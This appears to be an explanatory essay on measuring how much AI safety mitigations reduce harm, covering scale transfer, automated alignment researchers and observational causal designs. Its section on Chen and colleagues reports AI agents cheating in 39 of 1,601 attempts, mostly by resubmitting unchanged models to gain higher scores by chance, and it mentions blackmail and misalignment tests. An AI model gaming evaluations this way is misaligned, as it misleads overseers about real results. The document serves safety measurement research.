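A large model may not be able to match the percentage-point fall in harm that a dataset produces in a small one. Suppose the dataset lowers the small model's harm rate from 20% to 10%, and the large model would have a rate of 9% without it. The large model's rate can't fall by 10 points. If the dataset instead halves harm in both models, the large model's rate falls to 4.5%. The developer has to decide whether it expects the percentage-point reduction or the proportional reduction to stay constant, and it cannot determine this from the results of a single small model.

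*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* states that experiments on proxies alone can never establish that an effect carries over to a larger scale, so someone has to test it at that scale. Proxies have a good record in predicting pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In one case, results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters. Predictions of benchmark scores have had mixed success, and several research groups found that their formulas held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. This is a problem for safety training, which usually changes that mix.

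Some behaviour does not appear in small models. A model that cannot plan blackmail will score zero with or without safety training, so the experiment shows no effect even if the training would matter a great deal in a more capable model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had this problem with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. No version of the model blackmailed anyone, whatever its training, so the blackmail test could not distinguish between versions. On another test, subtly misaligned answers rose from 1.0% in the original model to between 15.0% and 40.5% after reinforcement learning on three kinds of written rules. The count includes answers tagged as politically sensitive, so it is a loose measure of harm, but a developer that had looked only at blackmail would have missed the change.

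Researchers can also keep the large model and fine-tune it on the new data, as Kutasov and colleagues often did with Sonnet 4. This costs less than retraining the model with that data, but it may not have the same effect. In privacy research, for example, fine-tuning a model on the same private text several times makes it memorise far more than including the text once in pretraining does, so such experiments overstate how much a normally trained model would leak. Safety data may similarly have a stronger effect at the end of training than when months of other training follow it. It could also have a weaker effect at the end, if early training shapes how the model learns from later data.

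A developer can combine small and large experiments, for example by comparing twenty datasets on a small model, retesting the best two on a medium one, and training a single full-size branch without the better dataset. That branch only has to repeat training from the point where the dataset would have been added. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models and acknowledge that they lack systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

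### A test of transfer with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested transfer more directly. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and flattery of users. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The baseline was the same model without the new training. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

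share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a test of honesty has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. For each problem, Chen and colleagues combined these shares across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root. A method therefore scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of the benchmarks.

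Chen and colleagues used several controls that address weaknesses in the Claude experiments. The agents never saw test questions and did not know that one of the benchmarks existed. They had to describe each method in writing before they saw its results. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions, although losses too small for the test to detect could still get through. On all ten problems, the best method also improved the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Sonnet 4.5's training on honeypots had similarly failed to generalise.

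The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence of transfer, but the larger models were small by commercial standards, and a factor of 4.7 is small compared with the thousandfold gaps that proxy experiments are sometimes meant to cover.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selection inflates some of the scores, since each winning method was the best of about 150. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, apparently to get a higher score by chance. The cleanest evidence comes from audits with Petri, the automated auditor that Lynch and colleagues also used, because nobody chose the methods by their Petri results. In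 those audits, the winning methods beat the baseline in almost every comparison.

The same bias affects the comparison with human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while human ideas closed 20%. But the 28 human participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents had many attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later gave it a title that makes a narrower claim.

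The researchers also describe two results as suggestive because they ran each condition only once. When they removed the forum where the agents shared results, the share of the gap closed on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. When they removed the agents' survey of earlier research, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The two starting figures differ by about 6 points, which is as large as the apparent effect of the forum.

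The experiment closest to a real release used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After more than 50 attempts, a set of about 2,400 training examples brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The effect of either the small dataset or the full safety training is its gain over the checkpoint's starting score, so the 7-point difference between them does not measure the effect of the full training. Both start from the same checkpoint and may fix many of the same faults, like the filter and the training in the two-by-two example. The small dataset also had an advantage, since Sonnet 5 had been choosing its examples by their results on these audits. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through the extensive reinforcement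 learning on other tasks that a model normally goes through before release.

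## Comparisons over time when no experiment is possible

Developers often can no longer run an experiment by the time they ask what a mitigation did. They may have switched a filter on for everyone, deleted the old checkpoint, or decided that no user should go without the protection. They still have logs, incident counts and the dates of each change. Five designs use these records to estimate Y(0), the harm rate that would have occurred without the mitigation. Each replaces random assignment with an assumption about how that rate would have changed over time.

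### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series needs data only from the product that got the mitigation. The analyst fits a line to the harm rate before the launch, extends it past the launch, and measures how far the actual rate departs from it:

Y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·(t − t₀)·D_t + e_t

Here t is the month, t₀ is the launch month, and D_t is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. b is the trend before the launch, c is the immediate jump, d is the change in slope, and e_t is noise. The estimated effect in month t is c + d(t − t₀).

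In an invented example, the harm rate falls steadily from 8.0% in month 1 to 6.0% in month 6. A filter starts in month 7, and the next three rates are 4.6%, 4.2% and 3.8%. The average has dropped from 7.0% to 4.2%, or 2.8 percentage points. But continuing the earlier fall of 0.4 points a month would have given 5.6%, 5.2% and 4.8% without the filter, so the filter gets credit for 1 percentage point.

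That figure is right only if the old trend would have continued. The usual problem is another change in the same month, such as a new base model, because the design cannot separate its effect from the filter's. The trend may also have been about to end. If it continued in a straight line, the harm rate would reach zero in month 21, which is unlikely. If the rate would have levelled off at 6.0% without the filter, the filter lowered it by 1.4 percentage points in month 7 and 2.2 in month 9.

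### Difference-in-differences and the choice of scale

A comparison group helps with both problems, because it shows what happened in the same months to harm that the mitigation did not touch. Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Comparing changes in harm rates between a treated group and a comparison group relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the mitigation, the treated group's rate would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. This differs from exchangeability because the two groups may start with different harm rates.

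Suppose a developer filters questions about weapons but not drugs, and harm falls from 6% to 3% for weapons and from 5% to 4% for drugs. The estimated effect of the filter is (3 − 6) − (4 − 5), a fall of 2 percentage points. This assumes that without the filter, harm for weapons would also have fallen by 1 point, to 5%. If it would instead have fallen by one fifth, as harm for drugs did, it would have reached 4.8%, and the filter lowered harm by 1.8 points.

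The gap between 2 and 1.8 is small because the two categories started close together. Suppose instead that the filtered category goes from 10% to 7% and the unfiltered one from 2% to 1%. If both would have fallen by the same number of points without the filter, the filter lowered harm by 2 points. If both would have fallen by the same proportion, the filtered category should have halved to 5%, so the filter raised harm by 2 points. Trends can be parallel in both points and proportions only if the categories start at the same rate or the unfiltered category's rate does not change.

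An analyst who has seen the results can therefore choose whichever scale, proportions or percentage points, gives the more favourable answer, perhaps without noticing. The developer should record the scale, the comparison category and the dates before the launch. The choice of scale should depend on how the background change is likely to work. If the developer bans a tenth of abusive accounts across the product, harm probably falls by about a tenth in each category, which favours proportions. If it repairs a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred, every measured rate falls by about 1 percentage point, which favours percentage points. Older data can also help, since they show on which scale the two categories used to move together.

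The parallel trends assumption often fails because developers tend to treat the category with the worst recent figures, which would probably have improved anyway through regression to the mean. With safety training, there may be no untreated category, because training a model to be careful about weapons may also make it more careful about drugs. If drugs are the comparison category, subtracting the change in that category then removes part of the training's effect from the estimate.

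### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that replies in live use fell short of the company's guidelines less often than with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The estimated reductions were 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot.

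Other protections arrived in the same weeks. On 2 September, OpenAI promised to introduce parental controls and route sensitive conversations to reasoning models within a month (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). In late September, it began testing a system that could switch models from one message to the next, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.

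Routing hard messages to other models could lower the measured rate whichever replies OpenAI counted. If it counted all of ChatGPT's replies, some of the improvement may come from those other models. If it counted only the default model's replies, the hard messages may have dropped out of the sample. For self-harm, OpenAI credits "additional safeguards and the improved model", so the 65% figure is not an estimate of the model's effect alone.

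Detection may have changed too. OpenAI warns that its tools evolve and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, and it does not say whether it used the same detector and grader in both periods. A small change in the detector has a large effect on the results when events are rare, and OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds all of these and wrongly flags another 0.01% of messages, so half of the flagged messages are harmless. If an update doubles the false alarms, two-thirds of the flagged messages are harmless. Assuming harmless messages never get a bad reply, the share of flagged messages with a bad reply then falls by a third, even though the replies are the same.

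The company's tests on fixed prompts avoid these problems and allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for both versions in 13 categories. Nine of these, including extremism and personal data, are outside the announced focus, and eight of those nine also improved. The table shows the scores as failure rates, with the unweighted average of the nine as the comparison group.

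| Test | August version | October version | Fall in points | Extra fall if trends are parallel in points | Extra fall if trends are parallel in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine other categories | 19.6% | 14.6% | 5.0 | – | – |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 46.9 | 41.9 | 34.3 |
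| Mental health (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 65.3 | 60.3 | 46.7 |

On both new tests, the improvement is far too large for a general trend to explain. Part of it may come from selection, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. On the older self-harm tests, the extra improvement is small, and in one case its size triples depending on the scale used. Sexual exploitation, which was not part of the announced focus, improved by 12.5 points, more than either self-harm category. All 13 categories got the same updated model, so this calculation removes only changes common to all of them, and it may also remove some real benefit of the distress training.

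Clinicians' ratings are further evidence that replies improved. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o, but because GPT-4o is an older model, this result cannot confirm the 65% to 80% figure. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. There is good evidence that the October model handles distress better, but much weaker evidence for the size of its effect in live use, because OpenAI reports no group of users who kept the August version during the same weeks. In internal testing of a later feature called safety summaries, OpenAI did compare replies with and without the feature, and found no meaningful difference in what users preferred in everyday chats.

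### Building a comparison group from several others

Sometimes no single group resembles the treated one, but a mixture of groups does. Synthetic control gives each untreated group j a weight w_j, with no negative weights and a total of 1, and chooses the weights so that the mixture tracks the treated group before the launch. Afterwards, the mixture stands in for the treated group without the mitigation:

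effect at time t = Y_treated,t − Σ w_j · Y_j,t

Suppose a developer launches a filter in one country, where the harm rate over the previous three months was 5.0%, 5.5% and 5.25%. Over the same months, the rate was 4%, 5% and 4% in Country A and 8%, 7% and 9% in Country B. A weighted average of three-quarters A and one-quarter B matches the treated country's rate exactly in each month. After the launch, the rate is 4.4% in A and 8.0% in B, so the weighted average is 5.3%. If the treated country's rate is 4.0%, the estimated effect is a fall of 1.3 percentage points.

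This method assumes that if a weighted average of other countries' harm rates tracked the treated country's rate before the launch, it would have kept tracking it without the intervention. With three months of data and twenty candidate countries, an analyst can nearly always find weights that fit, so a good fit is weak evidence for the assumption. If the treated country had the highest harm rate, which may be why the developer chose it, no weighted average of the other countries' rates can match it.

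*Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) explains that the method can handle some hidden causes because it treats them as lasting features of each group combined with shocks that hit all groups at a given time. If Country B reacts strongly to news about a jailbreak, a mixture that includes enough of B reacts as the treated country would. A shock confined to the treated country, such as a local school contract, still biases the result.

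### Staggered rollouts

When a filter reaches different regions at different times, those still waiting for it can serve as the comparison. For regions that got the filter in month g, the effect in a later month t is:

effect(g, t) = change from month g − 1 to t in those regions − the same change in regions still without the filter

If the developer chose the order at random, this is the randomised staged rollout described earlier. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that harm in early and late regions would have followed parallel trends without the filter. This assumption fails if the developer sends the filter first to the regions where harm is rising fastest, because harm there is already on a different trend. Pietrantuono and colleagues observe that software teams already release changes to a small share of traffic first and then expand in stages, but rarely plan these steps as causal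 comparisons.

The analysis can also go wrong by comparing a region that has just received a filter with one that already had it. Suppose two regions would both have a constant harm rate of 10% without the filter. The early region gets it in month 2 and drops to 6%, then rises to 8% in month 3 as attackers adapt. The late region gets it in month 3 and drops from 10% to 6%. The true first-month effect is −4 points in both. But an analyst who uses the early region as the comparison for the late one in month 3 gets (6 − 10) − (8 − 6), or −6 points, because the fading of the filter's effect in the early region is counted as a rise in background harm. A common regression, with one term for each region and one for each month, includes comparisons of this kind. Comparing only with regions that don't yet have the filter avoids the error, but the estimates stop once every region has it, so the design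 gives little evidence about whether the effect lasts.

### Proximal difference-in-differences

Parallel trends can fail even when both groups face the same events, because the people those events affect may make up a larger share of one group. In another invented case, a developer adds a filter to one product and compares it with an unfiltered one. Ordinary users get harmful answers in 1% of conversations throughout. For determined misusers, the rate without a filter rises from 10% to 20% when a new jailbreak spreads. Misusers account for 20% of conversations in the filtered product and 10% in the other.

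Without the filter, harm in the first product would rise from 2.8% to 4.8%. With it, harm rises only to 3.8%, so the filter prevents 1 percentage point of harm. But harm in the unfiltered product rises from 1.9% to 2.9%. Both products show a rise of 1 percentage point, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero.

If the developer could identify the misusers, it could compare similar users. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for when it cannot. The main application is medicine, where control patients often switch to the drug once a trial ends, so researchers cannot observe their long-run outcomes without it. Researchers fill the gap with health records of untreated patients elsewhere. Those patients may have different outcomes even when their recorded characteristics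 match, which the paper calls outcome drift. Ordinary difference-in-differences allows for a fixed gap between the groups, but it fails if the effect of a hidden factor, such as the misusers' intent here, changes over time. The paper notes that short online experiments supplemented with old user logs have the same problem.

Their method replaces the hidden factor with two measured proxies. In the invented case, the first proxy is whether a user had received an account warning before the filter launched. In both products, 60% of misusers and 10% of ordinary users had received one. The second proxy is when a user saw a promotional banner, a kind of proxy that Park and colleagues suggest. In the unfiltered product, half the conversations come from people who saw the banner early, of whom 5% are misusers, and half from people who saw it late, of whom 15% are misusers.

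The developer cannot see those percentages of misusers, but it can see everything it needs:

| Unfiltered product | Share with a warning | Rise in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the banner early | 12.5% | 0.5 points |
| Saw the banner late | 17.5% | 1.5 points |

A line through these two rows gives the expected rise as −2 + 20 × (share with a warning). In the filtered product, 20% of conversations come from users with a warning, so harm would have risen by 2 points without the filter, to 4.8%. The actual rate was 3.8%, so the method correctly estimates that the filter reduced harm by 1 point.

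In general, the method looks for a function d(W, X) that predicts the untreated change from the warning-type proxy W and the measured variables X. Within the comparison group, its errors must average zero at every value of the banner-type proxy Z:

E[Y_after − Y_before − d(W, X) | Z, X, comparison group] = 0

Adding d(W, X) to each treated unit's earlier outcome and averaging gives the missing Y(0). Park and colleagues recommend a version that also estimates weights to make the comparison group resemble the treated one. This version gives the right answer in large samples if either d or the weights are correct.

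The method needs several assumptions in exchange:

- Among users alike on both measured and hidden factors, harm would have followed the same trend in both products without the filter.
- Warnings depend on the hidden factor in the same way in both products.
- The timing of the banner has no link to the trend in harm except through the hidden factor.
- Every kind of user appears in both products.
- The proxies vary enough to capture the hidden factor. A yes-or-no warning could not separate three hidden types of user.

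Small violations of the assumption about trends can matter. If the filtered product issued warnings more freely, to 15% of its ordinary users instead of 10%, the predicted rise would be 2.8 points, and the filter would get credit for 1.8 points instead of 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested directly, but they offer a check that can sometimes expose a failure if several measurements were taken before the change.

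In simulations with 500 repetitions of 500 subjects each, the recommended version of the method had little bias when at least one of its two parts was correct, though its intervals contained the true value slightly too rarely in the non-linear case. Three existing methods, including one that combines synthetic control with difference-in-differences, were more biased. This comparison favored the new method because the simulated data had the structure it assumes. However, the new method still did better in nearly all cases under mild or moderate violations of key assumptions.

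They also built a synthetic study from real Alzheimer's data, hiding each patient's initial score on a cognitive test. The new method's error was −0.005, against −0.54 to −0.90 for the three alternatives. Its standard error was 0.478, so if the result comes from a single synthetic dataset, as it appears to, the error was this small partly by luck. Two of the alternatives also gave estimates within two standard errors of the truth. The results justify trying the method where a developer has believable proxies, but they do not show that it works on logs of AI misuse.

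### Anthropic's figures on distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's output. Companies that do this without permission may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that the company has reduced the rate of distillation by more than 90%, and gives "early evidence" that distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the second figure is based on reasoning tokens, the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. Distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer of these than before.

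Anthropic's reported fall in distillation attacks comes from a before-and-after comparison of a package of measures. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for persistent abusers. The measures came in over several weeks, some of them with new models, so the whole fall cannot be credited to any one of them. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, one restriction applied to developer accounts created since 31 August, and Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests on 24 September.

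The account restriction suggests a better design. Anthropic could compare suspicious accounts created just before 31 August with those created just after, in the same weeks and on the same models. The comparison would fail if distillers learned of the restriction and moved their work to older accounts.

The size of the fall also depends on what happened in the earlier period. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. If the earlier period includes that campaign, its end may explain some of the fall. Suppose the campaign accounted for 70% of the data extracted and stopped for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. A total fall of 90% would then mean that the safeguards cut the remaining extraction by 67%, and a total fall of 99% would mean that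 they cut it by 97%. Even under this invented assumption, the safeguards had a large effect, and a tenfold to hundredfold drop is hard to explain by ordinary variation.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and its detection changed because one of the new defences was spotting links between accounts. Anthropic's earlier post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to evade detection. If Anthropic had recognised 80% of extraction before the new defences and 40% afterwards, because the remaining distillers hid better, a measured fall of 90% would be a true fall of 80%. If its detection had improved from 40% to 80%, the true fall would be 95%. Rerunning the new detector on the old logs would help correct for better detection, but not for distillers who have learned to evade the detector.

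Anthropic measured all these figures itself. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the company does not know how long the protections will withstand new techniques. A fall over a few weeks may therefore be real but temporary.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

A distiller blocked from Claude's reasoning can switch to another company's model or train on Claude's final answers, which are less useful but still worth having. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic's figures cannot rule out a move to other providers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the February campaigns were already hard to measure because nobody knows how much the same laboratories also used other American models. Anthropic says the problem needs action across the industry.

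To estimate how much harm a mitigation prevented in total, the developer has to subtract whatever moved:

total harm prevented = fall in the protected product − rise elsewhere caused by the mitigation

Suppose a filter reduces harmful answers in one product from 1,000 a month to 400, but the people it blocks obtain 300 a month from a rival product instead. The filter has prevented only 300 harmful answers a month overall. A difference-in-differences analysis that uses the rival as the comparison group would subtract the rival's increase of 300 from the first product's change of −600, giving an estimate of −900, three times the true reduction.

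When treating one unit can affect others, Paschalidis and colleagues define the effect by comparing outcomes under two complete patterns of treatment, such as every product protected and none protected. Their model can estimate this effect from a single history, but the researcher must already know which units influence one another. They applied it to vaccination and COVID-19 deaths in American counties. AI companies rarely know which rivals their banned users turn to, so a developer with data only from its own product should limit its claim to that product.

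### More reports, fewer incidents

Public counts of AI incidents seem to avoid this limit because they can cover every company, but they depend on what people report:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that people report

Suppose a database records 40 incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next. If the share of incidents reported rose from 20% to 40%, perhaps after a new law or a well-publicised case, actual incidents fell from 200 to 150. Recorded incidents can also fall while actual incidents rise, for example when journalists lose interest or a company closes its complaints page.

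Reporting delays make harm appear to fall in recent months, even when reporting habits stay the same. If only 60% of incidents reach the database within a month, the latest month will always show about 40% fewer incidents than occurred. An analyst can give every month the same reporting window, for example by counting only the reports that arrived within 30 days of the incident.

A comparison group can remove the effect of a change in reporting if the change affects both groups alike. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share reported, so the comparison has to use ratios rather than differences. Suppose reports of the harm that a mitigation targets rise from 40 to 50, while reports of an untargeted harm rise from 30 to 60. If the share reported doubled for both and the untargeted harm stayed constant, there would have been 80 reports of the targeted harm without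 the mitigation. There were 50, a reduction of 37.5%. If a law required companies to report the targeted harm but not the other, reporting would rise more for the targeted harm, and the mitigation would look less effective than it was.

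## Testing the assumptions and limiting the claim

Every comparison over time, like the simple comparison of Release A with Release B, relies on an assumption about a harm rate that nobody observed. Researchers disagree about whether data can test such assumptions. Russo describes causal assumptions, including no confounding, as "subject to statistical test". *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* calls exchangeability, which is nearly the same as no confounding, untestable from observational data alone.

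An assumption about Y(0), the harm that would have occurred without the intervention, often has consequences that an analyst can check. The check may show that the assumption is false, but it cannot show that the assumption is true, because other assumptions would have the same consequences.

### What a test can refute

A developer that has only the two harm rates, 12% and 5%, cannot test its causal assumptions, because a model with two unknowns, the starting harm rate and the training's effect, fits any two rates exactly. Moneta and Russo make the general point, in econometric terms, that only "over-identified" systems can be tested statistically. These systems impose more restrictions than the analyst needs to work out the unknowns.

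Splitting the results by topic can supply the extra restriction. Suppose half the prompts in the invented case are about weapons, which the training covered, and half are about fraud, which it left out.

| Prompts | Release A | Release B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 16% | 5% | −11 |
| Fraud | 8% | 5% | −3 |
| All | 12% | 5% | −7 |

If the training was the only relevant change and had no effect on fraud, the fraud rate should be the same in both releases. It fell by 3 points, so unless this is chance, at least one of the two assumptions is false. The table does not show which, as a new base model may have lowered harm on both topics, or the training may have made the model more cautious about fraud too. Even if the fraud rate had stayed at 8%, the developer could not have concluded that nothing else changed, because a new filter for weapons questions would not affect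 the fraud rate.

Causal graphs have the same limit. Moneta and Russo consider three variables in which X is related to Y and Y to W, but X and W are unrelated among cases with the same Y. Under two standard rules for reading graphs from data, this pattern rules out X → Y ← W and any direct link between X and W. It leaves three graphs:

X → Y → W

X ← Y ← W

X ← Y → W

More data on the same three variables will not distinguish between the graphs. If X is the safety training, Y is refusals and W is harmful answers, the first graph is the only one in which the training comes before the refusals. The developer knows that order from its training log, not from a statistical test.

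Tests of this kind can still seriously weaken a causal claim. Moneta and Russo recount a dispute over Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's 1982 account of how money affected income and prices in Britain. Friedman and Schwartz assumed that the money stock was determined outside the system and that the relations in their money-demand equation stayed constant. David Hendry and Neil Ericsson tested both assumptions on the same British data and rejected them. Moneta and Russo describe such assumptions as ones that data can test, or that "at least have testable implications". The second description is safer, and it brings Russo's later view close to the one in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*.

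### Invariance and exogeneity

Russo follows the philosopher Karl Popper in stating a causal hypothesis first and then testing it, but unlike him, she does not limit tests to attempts at refutation. She accepts a causal link if the statistical model fits and passes tests of invariance and exogeneity, and if the result agrees with background knowledge. Even then, she regards the conclusion as fallible.

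An invariance test might check whether a relation stays the same under intervention or across survey waves. Russo requires stability before she interprets a number as a causal effect, though she does not think causation consists in stability.

Exogeneity allows an analyst to study how the outcome responds to the cause without also modelling how the cause came about. With T for the training and H for harm, the analyst splits their joint distribution into two factors:

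p(T, H) = p(T) × p(H | T)

The first factor describes which products get the training, and the second describes harm given the training. If T is exogenous, the analyst can ignore the first factor when estimating the second. Exogeneity fails if the developer adds training where it expects harm to get worse, because the decision then carries information about harm. A developer with many products can check whether last quarter's harm rates predict which products got the training this quarter. If they do, it has found a problem, but a negative result doesn't rule one out, because an unrecorded concern may still have guided the choice.

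Russo's worked example is a study by Adams and colleagues, which used three surveys of older Americans from 1993 to 1998. They tested the hypotheses that health has no causal effect on wealth and that wealth has none on health. They used the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which wealth "Granger-causes" health only if past wealth helps to predict present health beyond what past health and other relevant history already predict. They then checked whether the relations held across survey waves.

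Russo reports that the relation between current health and past wealth was largely unstable, and on that basis she accepts that wealth has no effect on health. That inference is weak, because the relation would also be unstable if wealth affected health by different amounts at different times. Granger's definition can also lead to the opposite error, finding an effect where there is none. A lifelong habit of planning ahead might make people both richer and healthier, and past wealth would then predict health without affecting it.

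Other economists criticised the study soon after it appeared. Hoover agreed that invariance is an important sign of causation but doubted Adams and colleagues' evidence for it. Florens objected to their definition of non-causality and to their tests. Several commentators wanted a structural model, which would set out the mechanism linking health and wealth.

*"Healthy, Wealthy and Wise?" Revisited*, by Stowasser, Heiss and colleagues, reanalysed the question using later waves of the survey, with more years and a wider range of ages. One of the researchers, Daniel McFadden, had also worked on the original study. Their conclusions depended critically on which periods they used, and the longer panels made the biggest difference. They could rule out an effect of socio-economic status for fewer health conditions than the original study had. They judge the approach not very informative unless hidden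 common factors are controlled for. A developer that finds a stable relation across three releases should likewise expect some of its own results to no longer hold by the tenth.

### Negative-control harms

A negative control is an outcome or period that the mitigation cannot affect. If the developer's method shows an "effect" there, it is measuring something other than the mitigation's effect. Fraud was a negative control in the table above, and the method failed this test because fraud fell by 3 points.

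The best control shares as many suspected confounders as possible with the targeted harm but is unaffected by the mitigation. These aims conflict. Fraud questions go to the same base model and judge as weapons questions, so they are a good control for changes in either, but they are similar enough that safety training on weapons could affect them too. A separate product that runs on a different model avoids this spillover, but its harm rate will not reflect a change in the base model. A good control is easier to find when the mitigation is a filter. If a filter reads only English, it does not affect harm in Korean conversations, which still responds to most other changes in the product.

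A failure therefore means either that something else lowered harm or that the mitigation affected more harms than the developer thought. A pass is evidence against confounders that would affect both harms, if the test was large enough to detect them. With 100 fraud prompts per release, a true fall from 8% to 5% would be statistically significant only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,050 prompts per release.

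### Placebo dates and earlier trends

In a placebo test, the analyst pretends that the mitigation began on a date when it did not and runs the same analysis. In the earlier example, a filter started in month 7, after harm had fallen steadily from 8.0% to 6.0%, and comparing averages before and after the launch credited it with a 2.8-point reduction. If the analyst pretends that the filter started in month 4 and uses only the first six months of data, the average falls from 7.6% to 6.4%. The same method therefore gives an effect of 1.2 points, even though the filter had not yet started. Extending the trend from months 1 to 3 into months 4 to 6 gives the correct effect of zero.

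The developer should drop the method that compares averages, because it failed the test. The method that extends the trend passed, which shows only that it does not produce a false effect from this particular trend.

Past upgrades can serve the same purpose when comparing releases. Suppose the developer's last four upgrades before Release B included no new safety training. On the same test, the harm rate went from 20% to 19%, 15%, 18% and then 12% for Release A, with changes of −1, −4, +3 and −6 points. The 7-point fall from A to B is larger than any of these. But if Release B's safety training did nothing and all five upgrades were alike, the latest would still have a one-in-five chance of showing the largest fall.

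A developer comparing a treated group with an untreated one should check whether harm followed similar trends in both before the launch. If harm was already falling by 0.5 points a month in the treated group and by 0.2 in the other, that difference alone would produce an apparent effect of 0.9 points after three months. Similar earlier trends make the parallel-trends assumption more believable, but they do not show what would have happened after the launch without the intervention. The trends may also look similar only because the data are noisy. If monthly rates vary randomly by about 1 point, four months of data will usually be too little to detect a difference of 0.3 points a month.

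### Stability across languages and harm types

Russo's requirement of invariance suggests checking whether the fall appears in every language and for every type of harm. A fall that comes from one odd cluster of prompts is more likely to be a quirk of the test. But a consistent fall is limited evidence that the mitigation caused it, because a better base model would probably also lower harm in every language.

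An uneven pattern can be better evidence than an even one if the developer predicted it. Suppose all the training examples were in English, and harm falls by 11 points on the English weapons prompts but only 3 on their Hindi translations. The relation is unstable, so it fails Russo's test as she states it. But we would expect this pattern if the training works mainly in English and the other changes lower harm by about 3 points in every language. The new base model could explain the pattern only if it had improved much more in English than in Hindi.

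The developer has to write the prediction down before seeing the results, because with ten languages and ten types of harm, anyone can find an uneven pattern afterwards and make up an explanation for it.

### Removing the mitigation

The strongest of these tests is to take the mitigation away. A developer could turn a filter off for a week on a low-risk topic and then turn it on again. If harm rises and then falls back, any rival explanation has to fit the timing of the filter's launch, removal and return. If harm stays low, the filter may have done nothing, the people it blocked may have left, or a newer safeguard may now catch the same requests.

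Suppose that a branch of Release B trained without the safety dataset gives harmful answers to 13% of weapons prompts and 5% of fraud prompts, or 9% overall. The harmful-answer rate on fraud prompts is 5% with or without the safety training, so the training did not spill over to fraud, and the other changes produced the 3-point fall there. On weapons prompts, the training lowered the rate from 13% to 5%, which accounts for 4 of the 7 points of the overall fall.

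Removal succeeds where the other tests could not because it adds experimental data. The objection in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* concerns only observational data, so it does not apply to removal.

### Checking the checks

A check that is too weak to detect a problem will pass however serious the problem is. The developer can measure how well a check detects problems by planting one on purpose. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, built this step into a system in which language models plan and write causal analyses. The system generates one artificial dataset in which the assumptions hold and up to three that each break one assumption, for example by giving two groups different trends. It approves the analysis code only if the code recovers the known effect in the first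 dataset and flags the planted fault in the others. If the code still fails after 12 rounds, the system returns the last version without approval.

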